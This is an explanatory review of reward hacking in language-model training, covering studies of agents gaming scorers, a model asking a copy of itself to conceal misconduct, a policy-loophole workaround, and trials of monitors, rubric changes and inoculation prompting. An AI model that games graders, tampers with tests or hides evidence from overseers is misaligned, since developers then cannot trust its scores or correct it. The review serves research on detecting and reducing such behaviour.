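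The investigators inferred motives from what the agents wrote in their private reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining the attack. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials that the group could use. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

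The agents' reasoning also does not explain why they tried so hard to pass. As METR had pointed out about o3, a score in an evaluation is not a reward, so the behaviour must come from something the model learned earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

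### Published behaviour documents

The ExploitGym paper described a test, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents about how the companies want their models to behave in general. These documents disclose part of the criteria. OpenAI considers whether answers agree with the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, and its expert testers judge new models against it. But the Model Spec does not disclose the weights, reward models or rubrics that turn its principles into a score. Google's guidance to site owners after Panda similarly disclosed only part of its criteria.

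OpenAI wants the Model Spec to give people a clearer view of what it aims for in training and evaluation, and Anthropic has argued that its constitution helps people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. Neither reason for publishing has much to do with gaming. Both companies also want their models to absorb the principles, whereas a search company does not want spammers to absorb its ranking signals.

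The reward used to train the GPT-4o update favoured behaviour that OpenAI's published principles discouraged. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the updated model was breaking the rule rather than following its wording and missing its point. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them. Critics could still use the document to point out that the flattery failed the company's own standard.

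The clearest case of a model following the letter of a policy but missing its purpose comes from a customer service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply an airline policy that barred changes to the cheapest tickets. The model found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification. The benchmark scored the workaround as a failure, but Anthropic presented it in its announcement as creative problem solving that could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

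Nobody appears to have demonstrated the same thing with the Model Spec or the constitution. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a related possibility, that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the overseers reward instead of reasoning from the Model Spec. If it guessed wrong, it might revise its guess but continue trying to work out what they reward. Such a model would obey the document wherever it expected graders to enforce it, and its test answers would look the same as those of a model that accepted the principles.

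### Habit or pursuit

It is disputed whether models know the criteria they are graded on or only have habits that those criteria once rewarded. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and finds that much of the annoying behaviour of coding models looks like reflex. A model can readily agree that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and then go on making them, which is hard to explain if it is pursuing approval.

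A researcher behind the metagaming work objected in the comments that evidence from many models shows they adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the experiments with contrasting beliefs. The essay's author accepted those results. The two sides still disagreed, mostly about how often models behave this way in everyday use, and each relied partly on its own experience to judge that.

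Goblins fit the description of a reflex well. The late o3 checkpoint's behavior does not, because whether it kept its promises depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. The ExploitGym agents also changed their plans to suit what they believed about the scorer, which a fixed habit would not explain.

METR's instructions to o3 not to cheat cannot show whether the model cheats out of habit or in pursuit of a high score. A model acting from habit would ignore the instructions, and so would a model pursuing a high score, because the user's instructions did not affect the score. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about the scorer.

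Future models may leave less evidence of either kind. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR warns that it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

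## Trials of ways to keep a reward signal informative

If gaming becomes less visible after a correction, the model may be gaming less or gaming in ways that are harder to detect. A trial needs a reference score to tell the two apart. A stronger judge reduced false credits in the runs described earlier, but using it to grade every answer at every step is expensive. Most corrections researchers have tried therefore keep a flawed judge and try to limit the effects of its errors.

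### Leaving out random criteria

A policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one criterion normally gets credit for it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this credit unreliable by leaving out a new random share of each rubric's criteria at each step, while always keeping at least three. It calculates the usual weighted score from the remaining criteria. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

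The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two judges' scores. In the medical run without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

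The table gives the peak score from the stronger judge, and averages over steps 400 to 600 for that score and the gap.

| Subject | Criteria left out | Peak score | Later score | Later gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
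| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The peaks were similar, so a team that can occasionally check results with a stronger judge could get most of the benefit without dropout by stopping training at the peak.

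The medical gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a run with half the criteria left out averaged 26.2%, against 23.2% without dropout, but a second dropout run averaged only 23.1%. Almost every other configuration was run only once.

Random variation in the criteria should not change which answers have the highest average reward, as noted in the discussion of deliberate vagueness. Yang and colleagues likewise find that dropout only scales down an answer's expected lead over its group, at least before GRPO standardises the scores. But dropout also adds noise, and it adds more when the same lead comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average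 2 points, but the first is always either 0 or 4, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that training may therefore be slower to pick up tricks that depend on one criterion.

A policy that knew about dropout could not predict which criteria would count next, but it could still score well by superficially satisfying all of them. The policies in these runs earned about 98% of the full medical rubric's reward in training, with or without dropout. Dropout therefore probably offers less protection against a model that can read the whole rubric and plan for it, though the trial did not test this.

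Repeated criteria also weaken the protection. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' "block dropout" keeps or drops them as a group, which raises that chance to 50%. It improved the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the configuration with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs block dropout did worse than ordinary dropout.

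Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between the policy's answers. In the medical trial it scored 27.0%, below the run with no correction. Yang and colleagues suspect that it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

### Rewriting the rubric as the policy learns

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises badly worded criteria, which dropout leaves in the rubric. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it with asking.

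To measure this kind of error, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Both judges therefore gave credit less often when the required content was missing, but they still gave it in most cases.

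MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score on that criterion is the lowest of the three.

After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that keep optional criteria below essential ones. It also proposes clearer wording when the policy's answers show that a criterion is ambiguous. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system adopts the new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers, and if a further review finds that the requirement has not changed.

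GPT-5.5 graded the models' accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.02 with MetaRubric. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

The largest of these gains, for Gemma-e2b, was large mostly because the GRPO baseline was weak. The model scored 51.6% with GRPO and 72.0% with MetaRubric, but 70.8% with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. With Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO scored 13.28, slightly better than MetaRubric. Each configuration had one run, so these small differences between Dr. GRPO and MetaRubric could be due to chance.

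Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh policy on the final revised rubric. This policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than ordinary GRPO in the main comparison. They suggest that the rubric helps most when it matches the errors the policy is currently making. If this holds up in repeated runs, a developer could not correct a rubric once and reuse it for every later model.

Disclosure should do less harm to MetaRubric than to a method that depends on surprise. A policy shown the criterion "asks for the patient's location" can earn the credit by asking, which improves its answer. It could still try to get the credit from the judge without including the required content. A policy with access to the whole procedure might also try to influence the revisions, since they start from its own answers. The reference panel and the fixed requirements limit what it could achieve this way.

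### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including one that led a public ranking at the time. All five had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

To test for length bias, the researchers compared each wrong answer to a school maths problem with a short correct answer and a long correct one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, usually chose the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Developers had trained several newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. These models had the opposite bias, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

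Every model also preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the correct answer contained such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model had judged correctly without a user's suggestion. When a user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

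The correction changes the model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h, just before the model turns it into a score. The researchers average h over many long correct answers and subtract the average over short correct answers to the same questions. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for length. They then replace h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If h were (3, 4) and the first number represented length, the result would be (0, 4). The score can then no longer depend on length through that direction, and nobody has to retrain the model.

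In the DeBERTa-based model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

A similar correction for overconfidence raised the correlation between one model's stated confidence and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered another model's from 0.35 to 0.13. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The model apparently represents the two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

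If the correction removes a bias, a policy gains nothing from knowing the bias existed. But a policy might find an aspect of length that the single direction does not capture. Fein and colleagues tested the corrected models by selecting among finished answers and did not train a policy against them, so whether a policy would find such an aspect remains open.

### Penalising an exploit when a monitor detects it

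A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and look for the exploit itself. In one benchmark of such interventions, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The prompt named the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), and a loophole let the model replace it with its own version. Before this training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without any intervention, it discovered the loophole in every training run within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards hacked 79% of new problems.

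The researchers compared two uses of a monitor. One subtracted a penalty from the reward for any answer the monitor flagged, and the other excluded flagged answers from training. With a monitor that was always right, the penalty reduced hacking to about zero, and exclusion reduced it to 0.9%. Both of the resulting models solved slightly more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. With labels that were right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of three runs failed. The arithmetic explains how. A correct solution earned 3 points, the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty took away 3. A hack that the monitor caught therefore earned 0.5 and one that it missed earned 3.5, so hacks earned an average of

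0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average on problems that the model could not solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more heavily when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

A monitor that read the model's internal activity was right only 80% of the time, yet a penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three runs, so accuracy alone did not determine the outcome. An LLM judge caught most hacks but wrongly flagged many honest answers. A penalty based on the judge also kept hacking down, though the model learned less programming.

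In one failed run with the LLM judge, the policy's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The policy had not been given any information about this weakness. A policy with that information could presumably exploit the weakness sooner.

The same danger explains OpenAI's stated practice of keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, away from the automated graders used in training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, training would favour models that hack without writing about it, and people who monitor the reasoning would lose evidence. The practice does not directly reduce gaming. It does not rely on keeping the model unaware of it, since a model that knows the graders can't see its reasoning still earns no extra reward for hiding it from them. A model might still hide its reasoning for other reasons, such as expecting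 people to read it.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting means instructing a model to use an exploit during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on models that learn by imitating examples. In one experiment, every example was a program that produced the right answer for a visible test case and failed on other inputs. They added an instruction to the training prompts to write that kind of program, then left it out when they tested the model.

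The model hacked less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, probably because the flawed programs still taught it to write code in the right form. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much less well, so a difference between training and test prompts does not alone explain the effect.

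The usual explanation is that if training rewards a hack when the prompt asks for a proper solution, the model becomes more likely to hack when asked for a proper solution. If the prompt asks for the hack instead, the model can produce it by following instructions, so training is less likely to change its behaviour under ordinary prompts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels training data with the strength of the evaluation, so that the model can learn how behaviour should differ under better oversight. Its experiments are small proofs of concept.

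Hiding an exploit from a policy offers little protection, but disclosing it can influence whether the policy learns to use it on request or against people's wishes. If the policy learns to use it on request, the developer can stop asking when training ends. A search company has a stronger case for secrecy because it has no such control over site owners, who can game the ranking for as long as it pays if they know the criteria.

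In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to test prompts that permit reward hacking. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in other settings, such as a scenario where an AI could frame a colleague to expand its own role. When the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but their scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

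The researchers then put the permission into about 56,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 steps. This is some evidence that knowing about exploits helps a model find them sooner, although the documents' approval of reward hacking may also have contributed.

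Other evidence on inoculation is less encouraging. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by another group that found no measurable benefit. In the benchmark with the run_tests() loophole, after the researchers removed the prompt, some inoculated runs hacked little and others hacked almost all the time. One instruction that Wichers and colleagues used to discourage automatic agreement with users became much less effective when they changed "behave as if" to "respond as if".

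The unwanted behaviour may also remain in a form that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models seemed well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. A company that writes "do not exploit the tests" in its instructions could therefore trigger the exploitation it wants to prevent. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

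Even when inoculation works, it does not make the reward more informative. The policy still exploits the flaw during training, so its high scores on the problems where it does so do not reflect good solutions.

### Ensembles and repeated retraining

Earlier researchers often tried to reduce over-optimisation with an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and training uses, for example, the lowest score. This works when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and all three give a plain answer 0.6. Training then favours the plain answer, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the padded answer's is 0.4. If all three models overrate padding, the padded answer can still have the higher minimum score.

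The studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. One reason may be that models can share a bias. All five models in Fein and colleagues' audit scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant ones, so combining them would not remove that bias. Their length biases differed in direction and might partly cancel. A team using an ensemble must also train and run several models. Rubric Dropout works somewhat like an ensemble of smaller rubrics and adds no calls to the judge, but the same judge applies all of them, so its faults remain.

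Repeated retraining on fresh judgements makes sense because the new data include the unusual answers that the policy has begun to write. But no recent trial appears to isolate its effect on a language model's reward, and in the Kenyan study's simulations it eventually made the scoring rule worse. MetaRubric is the closest current method to repeated retraining, and its check against a reference panel is meant to prevent that kind of drift.

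### Conceal, patch or retrain

Suppose a team finds that its reward model gives padded answers an extra 0.30 points. Padding also makes an answer less clear, which lowers the rest of its score by 0.10. A useful explanation of the same length gets the same extra 0.30, plus 0.04 for quality. The trials give some idea of how each option would change these invented numbers.

If the team conceals the bias, a padded answer still scores 0.20 higher than a plain one, so training will favour padding. In the run_tests() benchmark, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. At an initial rate of 0.09%, it would have tried the hack about once every four steps, which was enough for it to learn the hack in every run. Padding is far more common than that in ordinary answers. Concealment is more useful against outsiders, who cannot get scores for thousands of attempts, and it may give the team time to prepare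 a correction.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length correlation in the DeBERTa-based model by 89%. If a patch reduces the bonus by the same proportion, about 0.03 remains, though this is only a rough guide because a correlation is not the same as a bonus. The padded answer then trails by 0.07. An imperfect patch can be enough, because the padded answer scores lower whenever the bonus is below 0.10.

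If the team retrains the reward model to penalize padding, it may overcorrect, as the developers of several newer models did. Suppose the bonus for long answers becomes a deduction of 0.05. A padded answer then scores 0.15 below a short one, but an answer with a useful explanation also scores 0.01 below the short one, so the policy will learn to leave the explanation out.

| Option | Padding's lead over a plain answer | Useful explanation's lead | If the policy knows |
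|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | +0.20 | +0.34 | It may start padding sooner |
| Patch | −0.07 | +0.07 | It gains nothing from padding |
| Retrain, with overcorrection | −0.15 | −0.01 | It may shorten useful answers sooner |

For a simple bias like this one, the team should patch the reward model first, then briefly train a policy against the patched model and check the answers with a stronger judge. If the bias is sycophancy, retraining is more promising, because the patch that Fein and colleagues tried would also remove helpful agreement. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers and still be easier to exploit, so the new training data should include the policy's own answers.

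Patching or retraining a judge does not remove bad answers it has already approved from the stored data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate answers by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed a set of tests o4-mini could tamper with. It had cheated in about 1.2% of these answers. After this training, several models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which they had not done before, and two of them eventually cheated on more than 96% of problems. The team in the example would therefore have to regrade its stored answers before using them to train another model.
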